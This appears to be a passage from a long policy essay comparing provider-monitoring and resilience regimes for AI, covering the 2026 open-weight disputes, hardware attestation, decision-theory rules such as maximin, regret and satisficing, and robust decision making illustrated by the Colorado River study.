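| Monitoring of API use | Support for local computing | Idle asset | As users move to one, the other loses its purpose |
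| Government teams auditing API providers | Defensive tools for local machines | Idle asset | One of them will have few users |
| Licence required to publish any weights | Public access to defensive tools | Active obstruction | Defenders lose models they can run themselves |
| Identity checks on every download | Support for local computing | Active obstruction | People can't freely share and adapt models |
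| Power to suspend a service | Defensive tools supplied through that service | Active obstruction | Suspension cuts off defenders too |
| Power to suspend a service | Defensive tools on local machines | None | Local tools keep working during a suspension |
| Training-compute thresholds | Software patching | None | Early warning gives defenders time |
| Monitoring of API use | Screening of DNA orders | None | Each can catch what the other misses |
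| Customer checks by cloud companies | Liability for deployers | None | Records help to show who ran the model |

The two regimes are only partly incompatible. Four of these eleven pairs don't conflict, and in two of those four, each side directly helps the other. Budget conflicts matter more to a small country than to a large one, since a bigger budget can ease them. An idle asset wastes money but does no other damage.

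Active obstruction is the serious kind of conflict, and whether it occurs often depends on how officials draft the rule. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of their users, "destroying the core of open access". A rule that required the same checks only for people renting hundreds of chips would not affect most downloads. A suspension order could exempt hospitals and security firms that the supplier had already verified. In June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone.

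### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Governments spent much of 2026 arguing about restricting the weights themselves, the most obstructive of these measures. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay with the same title as Gomes's paper, describes the previous American attempt, a January 2025 rule that controlled the export of certain closed model weights but excluded published ones. The government withdrew that rule four months later.

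The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". American firms need a government licence to deal with a company on that list. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials also considered limits on government purchasing and public security warnings.

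Uren thought the administration seemed "certain" to put some Chinese companies on the list. Zhou reports that it had not done so by mid-October, and the summer's debate about a ban ended without one. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August called open-weight models an important part of the foundation for American AI. Brookings, a think tank, argued that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Even Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, said his company had never advocated a ban, according to SiliconANGLE.

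Tech Policy Press took a position between the two camps. It called a ban "a terrible idea" but argued that open models should have to meet the same kind of risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. It thought the industry's campaign had conflated prohibiting models with regulating them.

Washington then turned to milder measures. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By November the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, which runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Two days later a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee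 (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. It grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". If the models had been closed, a provider regime would have supplied information about their use from the start.

China's government went further on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists the tests for restricted models: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations. The ranking test is clever because it won't go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The controls exempt models already in the public domain but cover new open releases, which the ministry listed among the cases for automatic licensing. Companies had to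 register exports of listed technologies from the day of the announcement, even though the draft was open for comment until 15 November.

The immediate effect was small. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by late October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the proposed size limit. But even an automatic licence gives officials a list of planned releases, and they could later stop granting licences automatically. In introducing Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the American think tank CNAS (2026) called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

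China's draft export controls would not restrict foreign use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted foreign access to models on Anthropic's own servers. If China enforced its draft strictly, foreign users would have to rely more on Chinese central services. Had the American order lasted, it would have driven foreign users away from American central services, perhaps towards open weights. The Chinese draft would also restrict exports of AI that finds software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This creates a problem for defenders abroad, who need such tools as much as attackers do.

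### What a ban could enforce

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Regulators would most obviously enforce an American ban against the companies that host models, the sites that distribute them and the firms that sell to the government, because these can be found and have something to lose. The largest models need dozens of accelerators, so enforcing the ban against cloud companies could end most legal commercial use of those models in the United States. It would do much less to stop people from using a smaller model that thousands already have on their laptops, and it would not stop a criminal who rents a server abroad.

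American courts might also limit a ban. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing regime include free-speech protections.

The new chip rule and American labs' defences against distillation already reduce the supply of open weights without a ban, and have delayed flagship models at DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). These measures affect only future models, but they don't require officials to police downloads.

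### Does restriction push AI use out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can make AI harder to govern. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, he expects some to use AI through informal channels, some to become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and some to move to providers outside Western regulation. The authorities would then see less than before. A government could keep more users in view by pairing a restriction with subsidised access to monitored services, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

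This is plausible, but most of his evidence is about other things. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade export controls on hardware, but not how many chips the controls kept out or what happens when a government restricts files that anyone can copy.

He also points out that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free programs such as Ollama make them easy to run at home. Publishing weights was largely unrestricted during this growth, so the growth can't be a reaction to a ban, but it does show how many copies a ban would have to deal with.

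The third piece of evidence is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees were evading a ban, as Gomes would predict. However, public AI tools are mostly chatbots that run on a provider's servers, so the provider could still monitor the use that the employer could no longer see.

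A better test would use usage figures from before, during and after the two-week halt in June to see how many of Anthropic's customers moved, and whether they went to another closed service or to open weights. Kitson relays a suggestion from CNBC that such restrictions may help Chinese competitors, which fits the argument.

Even if displacement is common, restriction may still reduce harm. Suppose that 100 would-be attackers use an open-weight model through hosting companies, whose monitoring stops 40 of them (all of these numbers are illustrative). A ban closes the hosts. If 30 of the 100 attackers move to unmonitored machines and the rest give up, the number who succeed falls from 60 to 30. If 80 of them move, it rises to 80. In general, if monitoring stops a share m of attackers and a share d would evade a ban, the ban reduces successful attacks only when

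d < 1 − m.

Displacement is therefore most dangerous where monitoring works well. If hosts stop 90 percent of attackers, a ban increases successful attacks once more than 10 percent of attackers find another route. If hosts don't monitor, a ban can't increase successful attacks in this calculation, however many attackers evade it. The formula leaves out harm to legitimate users, including defenders such as Hugging Face, and any capability attackers gain by moving.

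Gomes sees open weights as a way for poorer countries to avoid relying on foreign providers. But Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell the products around them, and that users end up dependent anyway.

### Restricting a model before its release

The displacement argument applies mainly to models that people can already get. When a regulator acts before release, there are no public copies to drive underground. Özcan and colleagues, who favour releasing models in tiers according to their demonstrated safety, stress that released weights can't be recalled. A government that wrongly delays a release can allow it a few months later, but it can't undo a release it wrongly permitted. This can justify restricting a dangerous model earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a service the provider could switch off.

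Gomes accepts that access limits and licensing can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He claims only that this reduction in risk may disappear without other safeguards.

How much a delay achieves depends on who else is about to publish. If an American developer holds back a model and a Chinese developer releases an equally capable one three months later, the delay has given defenders three months. This may be enough to patch the most exposed systems, but only if someone uses the time to do it. Since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing is better placed than Washington to hold back the next one.

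### Putting the checks into the chips

Gomes proposes letting the weights circulate and supervising the hardware. Under hardware attestation, a protected part of a chip produces a signed record of what the chip has done. He favours a design called FlexHEG, which seals the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks compliance. An inspector could confirm, without seeing the model or its data, that a training run stayed below a certain size.

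He proposes three rules to begin with. Chips would log every training run above a set size. The most capable models could run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to check in at intervals, and would lose some capability if they didn't.

The copying rule fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. A model that runs only on registered installations isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because downloading it is no longer enough to use it. For the strongest models, Gomes would in effect bring back a provider regime, with checks performed by the chip instead of the company.

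Existing chips are the hardest part of the transition, because most will never have the full mechanism and will keep working for years. Gomes compares this with the phase-out of leaded petrol, where new rules helped long before the last old car left the road. But pollution is roughly proportional to the number of old cars, whereas a cyberattack may need only a few old chips. Those chips also become more useful as models improve, just as laptops have.

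Military and industrial systems often have no internet connection, so they can't check in. Gomes would give them periodically renewed licences that the chip verifies offline. Today's secure hardware is also slow. Most of it protects only CPUs, and in tests with DeepSeek's models, GPUs were on average about twelve times faster.

Gomes thinks adoption will be harder than the engineering. NVIDIA designs most of the relevant chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so few firms would have to agree. But buyers may not want a chip that a foreign government could switch off, and a government could use the same mechanism against rivals or critics. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown and have the rules expire unless renewed. Even if everyone agreed tomorrow, a regulator would still face years in which most AI ran on chips without these controls.

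## Rules for judging a policy acceptable in both futures

A regulator that can't wait for better chips has to choose among the regimes it could set up now. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules that can lead to different policies.

Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on rejecting a policy when another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. None of the three regimes in this table can be rejected on that basis. The scores are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a policy must score at least 50 in each future to be acceptable.

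| Policy | Central-service future | Local-model future | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider regime | 90 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Resilience regime | 35 | 80 | 35 | 55 |
| Hybrid regime | 60 | 55 | 55 | 30 |

### Four rules applied to the same scores

Let w(c, s) be the score of policy c in future s, and p the probability of the central-service future. The oldest rule, which Manski traces to the eighteenth century, weights each score by the probability of its future and picks the policy with the highest expected value:

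maximise p × w(c, central) + (1 − p) × w(c, local).

This gives expected values of 20 + 70p for the provider regime, 80 − 45p for the resilience regime and 55 + 5p for the hybrid. The hybrid has the highest expected value only when p is between 0.50 and 35/65 (about 0.54), and it leads by at most 1.1 points. The resilience regime is highest below that range and the provider regime above it.

The other three rules do without probabilities. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares policies by their worst results:

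maximise, over c, the minimum over s of w(c, s).

Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest, so the hybrid comes first with a lowest score of 55, against 35 and 20 for the others. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used losses instead of scores, so he minimised the greatest loss. He proved that such solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed a rule based on regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future:

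minimise, over c, the maximum over s of [best score in s − w(c, s)].

Minimax regret favors the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The best scores are 90 in the central-service future and 80 in the local-model future. The provider regime's regrets are 0 and 60, the resilience regime's are 55 and 0, and the hybrid's are 30 and 25. The hybrid also comes first under this rule because its maximum regret, 30, is the smallest.

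Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, doubted that people make calculations like these. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, describes someone selling a house who settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. His word for this was "satisfice", as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Herbert Alexander Simon* records. When the outcome is uncertain, the seller's rule becomes:

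accept c if w(c, s) ≥ k for every s,

where k is the minimum. With k at 50, only the hybrid passes. Satisficing is the rule that tests directly whether a policy is acceptable. The other rules rank policies, and the policy at the top of a ranking may still be a bad one.

Simon also gave students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They disliked any option that could bring either a large profit or ruin, and they tried to invent options whose payoff depended less on the event. A hybrid regime is an option of this kind.

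### How an extra option reverses a ranking

Suppose an industry group proposes a fourth policy, very strict licensing with no preparation for local models, which scores 100 in the central-service future and 0 in the local-model future. This policy raises the best score in the central-service future from 90 to 100, so every other policy's regret there rises by 10.

| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
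|---|---|---|
| Provider regime | 60 | 60 |
| Resilience regime | 55 | 65 |
| Hybrid regime | 30 | 40 |
| Strict licensing only | – | 80 |

The resilience regime now ranks below the provider regime instead of above it, though neither has changed. The provider regime's largest regret is still 60 because it occurs in the local-model future, where the best score is still 80. If no hybrid were available, the government would switch from the resilience regime to the provider regime because of a policy it was never going to adopt.

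The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954. Manski quotes his objection in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) and replies that it rests on intuition. Manski thinks what matters is whether people end up worse off, and points out that when the rule selects a single policy, no other policy is at least as good in every future and better in at least one.

This doesn't stop people from gaming the rule. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that firms can do so when a planner is choosing among their projects. A lobby could likewise raise the provider regime's ranking, without improving the regime, by getting an extreme proposal onto the list.

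Officials can guard against this in two ways. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps a weaker requirement, which minimax regret does meet: adding options that would not be the sole best in any future can't shift the choice from one existing option to another. Officials therefore need to check most carefully the proposals that would score highest in some future, and ask whether anyone could carry them out. They can also apply the minimum before calculating regret. Even a minimum of 10 would remove the strict licensing policy and restore the original ranking. In this example the hybrid would beat the other two regimes even without these precautions, because on a 100-point scale no extra option can push its largest regret above 45, and theirs is never below 55.

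Maximin isn't vulnerable to this trick, but it has another weakness. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) examines which basic conditions each of these rules meets. One condition, explained in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), is that adding the same amount to every policy's score in one future shouldn't change the choice. Maximin fails it. Suppose better free security software adds 50 points to every policy in the local-model future, and scores can exceed 100. The provider regime's lowest score is now 70 and the hybrid's is 60, so maximin favours the provider regime, although it is still the worst of the three in the future that improved. Regrets don't change. Under satisficing, the provider regime becomes acceptable alongside the hybrid, which seems right because a safer world makes more policies good enough.

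Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with two futures and three options, where each cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the worst regret. Choosing an option at random would cost 0.5 on average, so the difference between the rules was small.

### When a hybrid fails

If a government could divide its effort between the two regimes and get a proportional share of each one's benefits, acceptable hybrids would be easy to find. Manski studies this situation with medical treatments, where a planner can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. His minimax-regret formula, applied to the table, gives the resilience regime a share of

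(80 − 20) / [(80 − 20) + (90 − 35)] = 60/115, or about 0.52.

The resulting scores are about 61 and 51, both above the minimum. In fact, any share between 0.50 and about 0.73 passes.

Regulators can't count on this, because half an agency does less than half the work of a whole one. Suppose the hybrid scores only 45 and 40, instead of the 62.5 and 50 that an even proportional split would give. Then no fixed policy is acceptable in both futures. Maximin and minimax regret still rank the hybrid first, since its lowest score is 40 and its largest regret is 45. A regulator that used only those rules would adopt a policy that fails in both futures.

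Fixed costs are one reason for such a shortfall. Suppose each regime needs 30 out of a budget of 100 for its legislation, offices, computer systems and senior staff before it does anything useful (the numbers in these examples are illustrative). A single regime has 70 left for its work. A hybrid pays the fixed costs twice and has 40 left, so each half gets 20, less than a third of what it would have alone. With a budget of 300, each half would get 120 instead of 270, or 44 percent. Large countries can therefore afford hybrids more easily than small ones.

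Some work is also ineffective below a certain scale. Suppose testing a new model before release takes 40 specialists, keeping up with software flaws takes another 40, and the government can hire only 60. If it split them evenly, neither team could do its job. The government would do better to staff one team fully and lend the remaining 20 people to an ally that runs the other programme.

Extra money won't help when a policy's measures obstruct each other. For example, a hybrid policy that required a licence to publish any model weights would undercut its own programme of defensive tools for local machines.

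Other measures reinforce each other, as when training-compute thresholds give software defenders early warning. The original hybrid's scores of 60 and 55 depend on a small amount of this reinforcement, because a proportional split that scored 60 in the central-service future would score only about 53 in the local-model future.

If no hybrid reaches the minimum score of 50, an acceptable policy has to change over time. Starting with the resilience regime means a smaller improvement is needed later. If the central-service future arrives, the score has to rise from 35 to 50, which is 27 percent of the way to the provider regime's 90. If the policy starts with the provider regime and the local-model future arrives, the score has to rise from 20 to 50, half the way to the resilience regime's 80. This comparison omits the cost and delay of switching, which real-options analysis takes into account.

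### Who sets the minimum, and for what

According to Simon, people who find no option that meets their standard either lower the standard or search for more options. A regulator will be tempted to lower the standard, because that is quick and lets its own plan pass. Someone else, probably the legislature, should therefore hold the power to lower the minimum standard, and any change should be public.

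Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that economists may properly study the consequences of value judgments they don't share, but left the choice of values to society. Specialists can estimate how many hospitals would lose service under each regime, but they have no special authority to decide how many is too many.

The legislature doesn't have to be very precise, because only the hybrid passes in the original table at any minimum above 35 and no higher than 55. At 35 the resilience regime also passes, and at 56 nothing does. An opponent could therefore defeat the hybrid by raising the minimum from 50 to 56, which is a good reason to fix the minimum before anyone sees the scores. Tying it to something observable, such as a rule that no emergency department may lose essential software for more than a day, would also make it harder to change.

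A single score can hide what people disagree about. Suppose the hybrid's 60 in the central-service future is the average of 70 for safety, 75 for access and 35 for liberty, which is low because the regime requires a lot of monitoring. Someone who puts liberty first would call that result a failure, and defending the average requires assuming that a point of safety is worth a point of liberty.

Simon had a way round this for values with no common denominator, such as the salary and the climate when comparing two jobs. Each value gets its own minimum:

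accept c if vᵢ(c, s) ≥ kᵢ for every value i and every future s.

Nobody then has to decide how much liberty a given gain in safety is worth. The scores can also be cruder, since each one only has to show whether a policy passes. Expected value and regret depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which is much harder to defend for something like liberty.

Setting separate minimums makes a policy pass six tests instead of two, so it is more likely that no policy passes. It also means that no gain in safety can make up for falling one point short on access, which is reasonable for basic rights but odd for subscription prices. A workable compromise is to set separate minimums for the few things that nobody should be able to trade away, and to combine the rest into one score. This does not settle whether citizens would accept the resulting institution.

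### Very unlikely futures

Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing protect against every listed future equally, however unlikely it is. Suppose an official adds a third future, in which a treaty halts nearly all advanced AI, and the hybrid scores 45 there because much of its spending is wasted. The hybrid is no longer acceptable, even if the chance of such a treaty is one in a thousand.

Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. When the decision is a single quantity, such as the share of a budget that goes to resilience, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many are listed. Whoever writes the list can therefore strongly influence the result.

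Still, an unlikely future may be too harmful to ignore. The treaty case would waste money, which a government can recover from, but a regime that left hospitals defenceless in an equally unlikely future would be much worse. One answer is to require a score of at least 50 in the main futures and a lower minimum, perhaps 20, in remote ones, where it would cover only irreversible harm. This protects people from disaster without rejecting every policy that does badly in some imaginable future.

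Anderson and Zachary suggest using whatever partial knowledge of the probabilities is available. Planners might agree that an extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it grew out of, without agreeing on a figure for either. They would then guard against the worst set of probabilities that fits what they know. In the treaty example, even a loose upper limit of 1 percent on the third future's probability would stop that future from determining the result.

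### The case for using probabilities

A Bayesian, who assigns a probability to every unknown and revises it as evidence comes in, would object to the other three rules. Suppose good evidence puts the probability of the central-service future at 95 percent. The provider regime's expected score is then 86.5 and the hybrid's is about 60, yet the other rules still select the hybrid because they don't use anything the regulator has learned about chip prices, the open-weight lag and the developers' plans.

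Savage came to hold a version of this view. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected value, using their own probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude from this literature that any rule without probabilities will sometimes break a condition that seems reasonable. The ranking reversal is an example. Savage preferred minimax regret to maximin because he thought maximin could lead people to ignore even extensive evidence. But Parmigiani later found the same flaw in minimax regret, as Sadler (2015) notes in *Minimax and the value of information*.

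Researchers who study deep uncertainty reply that a probability helps only if there is some reason to believe it. Manski calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on strong assumptions without the evidence to support them. In the original table, the recommendation changes twice as the probability of a central-service future rises from 0.49 to 0.55, and nobody can estimate that probability so finely. *Econometrics For Decision Making* also points out that Bayesians don't agree on a default to use when they have no credible estimate.

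When every future gets equal odds, the ranking of policies can depend on how someone has divided up the futures, even if nothing in the world changes. With two futures at 0.50 each, the hybrid and the resilience regime tie at 57.5. If the local-model future is split into one led by Chinese models and one led by American models, with the same scores in both, each of the three futures gets a third. The resilience regime then leads the hybrid by 65 to about 57.

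More research may not settle the matter. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) distinguishes uncertainty about facts, which more information can reduce, from uncertainty about what is possible, which more information may not reduce. She warns that governments that wait "until we know more" can seriously harm society without reaching better decisions.

The choice of policy can also change how likely each future is. A costly provider regime may push users towards local models, as in the earlier tipping example. Suppose the central-service future has a probability of 0.60 under the hybrid but only 0.45 under the provider regime. If the probability were 0.60 under both, the provider regime would have the higher expected score, 62 to 58. At 0.45, its expected score falls to 51.5 and the hybrid's is higher. A Bayesian analysis can handle this, but it needs a separate probability for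 each policy.

The Bayesian can fairly reply that the probability need not be precise, because all three policies have nearly the same expected score around 0.52, so a small error there lowers the expected score very little. If a regulator still strongly prefers the hybrid at that point, the scores must understate how bad it is to fall below the minimum of 50. Counting each point below the minimum three times would turn the provider regime's 20 into −40 and the resilience regime's 35 into 5. The hybrid would then have the highest expected score for any probability between about 0.31 and 0.76, instead of between 0.50 and 0.54. Much of the disagreement between the rules is therefore about how bad failure is, which a regulator can discuss without forecasting anything.

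A regulator can also use a range of probabilities. *Econometrics For Decision Making* describes a rule that selects the policy whose lowest expected score over the range is highest. If experts agree only that the central-service future has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, the hybrid ranks first with 57, against about 48 for each of the other two policies. If later evidence shifts the range to 0.7 to 0.9, the provider regime ranks first with 69, against 58.5 for the hybrid.

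Unlike plain maximin, this rule responds to evidence without requiring an exact forecast. But the provider regime would still score 20 in the local-model future, which the experts would by then give a 10 to 30 percent chance. Someone would have to decide whether that risk of an unacceptable result was too high. With many futures and uncertain scores, analysts need computers to search through thousands of combinations.

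## Stress-testing policies with robust decision making

In robust decision making (RDM), analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to repair it. They don't have to agree first on how likely each future is.

The method grew out of an early 1980s argument about computer simulations of combat at RAND, an American research organisation. After Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set sail on a two-month voyage to the South Atlantic. While the ships were at sea, RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the result. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions.

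A simulation that can't predict a battle may still help a navy decide which ships to send, if analysts run it many times under different assumptions and see which choices go badly. Steven Bankes named this use exploratory modelling in 1993. RAND researchers later combined it with a technique developed for the US Army after the Cold War, in which planners list the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they were wrong.

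*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as ordinary policy analysis run "backward". Experts usually agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy under it. If they can't agree, they argue about the forecast instead of the policy. With RDM, they start from a policy and look for futures in which it would fail.

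### Framing the decision

Everyone involved begins by sorting the problem into four parts, known by the initials XLRM. Here they are for a small model of AI deployment that a reader could rebuild in a spreadsheet. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Meaning | In the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the government's control | Open-weight lag, computing cost, severity of misuse, enforcement abroad |
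| L | Policy levers | A provider regime, a resilience regime and two hybrids |
| R | Relationships that turn X and L into outcomes | The damage formula below |
| M | Measures of success | Yearly damage from attacks, and a clinic's yearly AI bill |

Each uncertainty takes one of three values, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 futures.

| Uncertain input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
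| Computing cost of one attack | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Damage from one successful attack | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Share of the world's AI hosting that obeys monitoring rules | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Suppose that a closed model reveals a new class of software flaws. Defenders patch them at a steady pace until an open-weight model catches up, and then attackers use that model on whatever remains unpatched. The attackers have $400,000 a year between them for computing, so cheaper attacks mean more attacks. The yearly damage is

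($400,000 / cost per attack) × damage per success × (1 − m × e) × (1 − lag/T),

where m is the share of attackers that a monitored host stops, e is the share of hosting that obeys the rules, and T is the number of months defenders need to patch everything.

The provider regime has good monitoring and slow patching (m = 0.8, T = 24). The resilience regime has no monitoring but patches twice as fast (m = 0, T = 12). A hybrid with the same budget gets half the monitoring and half the gain in patching speed (m = 0.4, T = 16), and a hybrid with twice the budget gets both in full (m = 0.8, T = 12).

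An acceptable regime in a given future must keep the damage to no more than $200 million and the clinic's bill to no more than $50,000. Before regulation, the bill is $10,000, $20,000 or $40,000, depending on the cost of computing. Compliance costs add 50 percent to the bill under full monitoring and 25 percent under half-strength monitoring. A fuller version would also set limits for liberty and public spending, for instance that hosts log no more than half of all private requests.

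### Running the futures

In the future where every input has its middle value, attackers can afford 200 attacks, which would do $400 million of damage if nothing stopped them. Under the provider regime, monitoring lets 60 percent of them through and 75 percent of the flaws are still open, so the damage is $180 million and the regime passes. If computing costs half as much, the damage doubles to $360 million and the regime fails.

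Doing this for all 81 futures gives the following numbers of failures.

| Regime | Too much damage | Clinic's bill too high | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 34 | 27 | 58 |
| Resilience | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Hybrid, same budget | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Hybrid, double budget | 19 | 27 | 45 |

The double-budget hybrid limits damage best, but the resilience regime has the fewest failures overall. The difference comes entirely from the compliance cost. If full monitoring added 25 percent or less to the clinic's bill, the bill would never exceed the limit, and the double-budget hybrid would fail in only 19 futures. A regulator with these results would want to measure compliance costs first.

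### Finding out when a policy fails

A count shows how often a policy fails but not under what conditions. Scenario discovery uses a computer to search the runs for a few simple conditions that describe most of the failures. A widely used algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.

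Analysts judge the resulting conditions by two ratios:

coverage = failures that meet the conditions / all failures

density = failures that meet the conditions / all futures that meet the conditions.

In the AI model, the provider regime fails by allowing too much damage in 34 futures. An attack costs $2,000 or less and a successful one does at least $2 million of damage in 36 futures, and 28 of these are among those 34 failures. These two conditions therefore have a coverage of 28/34, or 82 percent, and a density of 28/36, or 78 percent.

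Adding a third condition, that no more than half of the world's hosting obeys the rules, leaves 24 futures, 21 of which are failures. Density rises to 88 percent but coverage falls to 62 percent, so the longer description gives fewer false alarms and misses more failures. It is also harder for a minister to remember.

The resilience regime is instead weak when the lag is short. It fails in two-thirds of futures with a 3-month lag, but never with a 12-month lag, because defenders finish patching in time.

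*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that PRIM tends to overfit, picking up accidents of the particular runs, and that it can settle on a description when a better one exists. According to Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology, earlier comparisons of the available algorithms were ad hoc and hard to reproduce. Analysts can guard against overfitting by repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and dropping conditions that don't appear consistently.

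Once planners know when a policy fails, they can revise it and test it again. Lempert and colleagues describe how California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency did this with its 2005 water plan. In a sample of 200 futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than expected in 120. Nearly all of these overruns came from a combination of three conditions: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than planners expected.

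Keeping the same early investments but reviewing them every five years cut failures to about 30. The agency chose this approach and added more water recycling and storage, which cut failures to 25. Doing everything at once would have eliminated almost all the failures, but it would have been much harder to carry out.

### The Colorado River study

The largest well-documented application of RDM concerns the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 agreement allocates 15 million acre-feet (about 18.5 billion cubic metres) of its water a year, half to four upstream states and half to three downstream states. In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, began to study whether the river would have enough water to meet these and other obligations until 2060. The Bureau first asked RAND to test whether RDM would suit the problem, and then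 used RDM for the main analysis. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues wrote RAND's report on the work.

The analysts combined six projections of demand, two ways of operating the system and 1,959 sequences of river flow into 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records and others from climate models. The Bureau already had a planning model that tracked twelve reservoirs month by month. Two of the main tests were whether enough water passed from the upstream to the downstream states, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

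Under existing management, the downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. The 1922 agreement promises the states exactly 15 million acre-feet a year, and a later treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. Conditions this dry had already occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, they appeared when the region was at least 2°F warmer and precipitation was less than 105 percent of its historical average, so a slight increase in rain and snow might not prevent them.

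The participants then put together four packages of measures, including desalination, water reuse and conservation. One package favoured reliability and another favoured the environment. A third contained every measure from those two, and the fourth contained only the measures they shared. In the simulations, a manager started the next measure in a package only when reservoirs or river flow fell below a set level.

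In futures with declining supply, the all-inclusive and reliability packages did most to keep Lake Mead from falling too low, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The package of common measures limited both the cost and the benefit but avoided the most controversial projects.

No package was best in every future. The states and the Bureau went ahead with the measures that had low regret across them and postponed the debate over the rest. Evan Bloom, who co-wrote the RAND report, later found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30 percent, even the full list of measures would probably be insufficient. The region would then need more drastic measures, such as water markets.

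The Bureau kept using this family of methods. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) discusses their use in choosing new operating policies for the river, and cites a drought that was longer and more severe than planners had expected.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

Several writers have suggested doing something similar for AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and don't adequately cover what happens when it fails. It proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a common set of scenarios, stating what they would do and when. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still say how they would respond to one. A regulator could look for gaps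 in the plans, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act.

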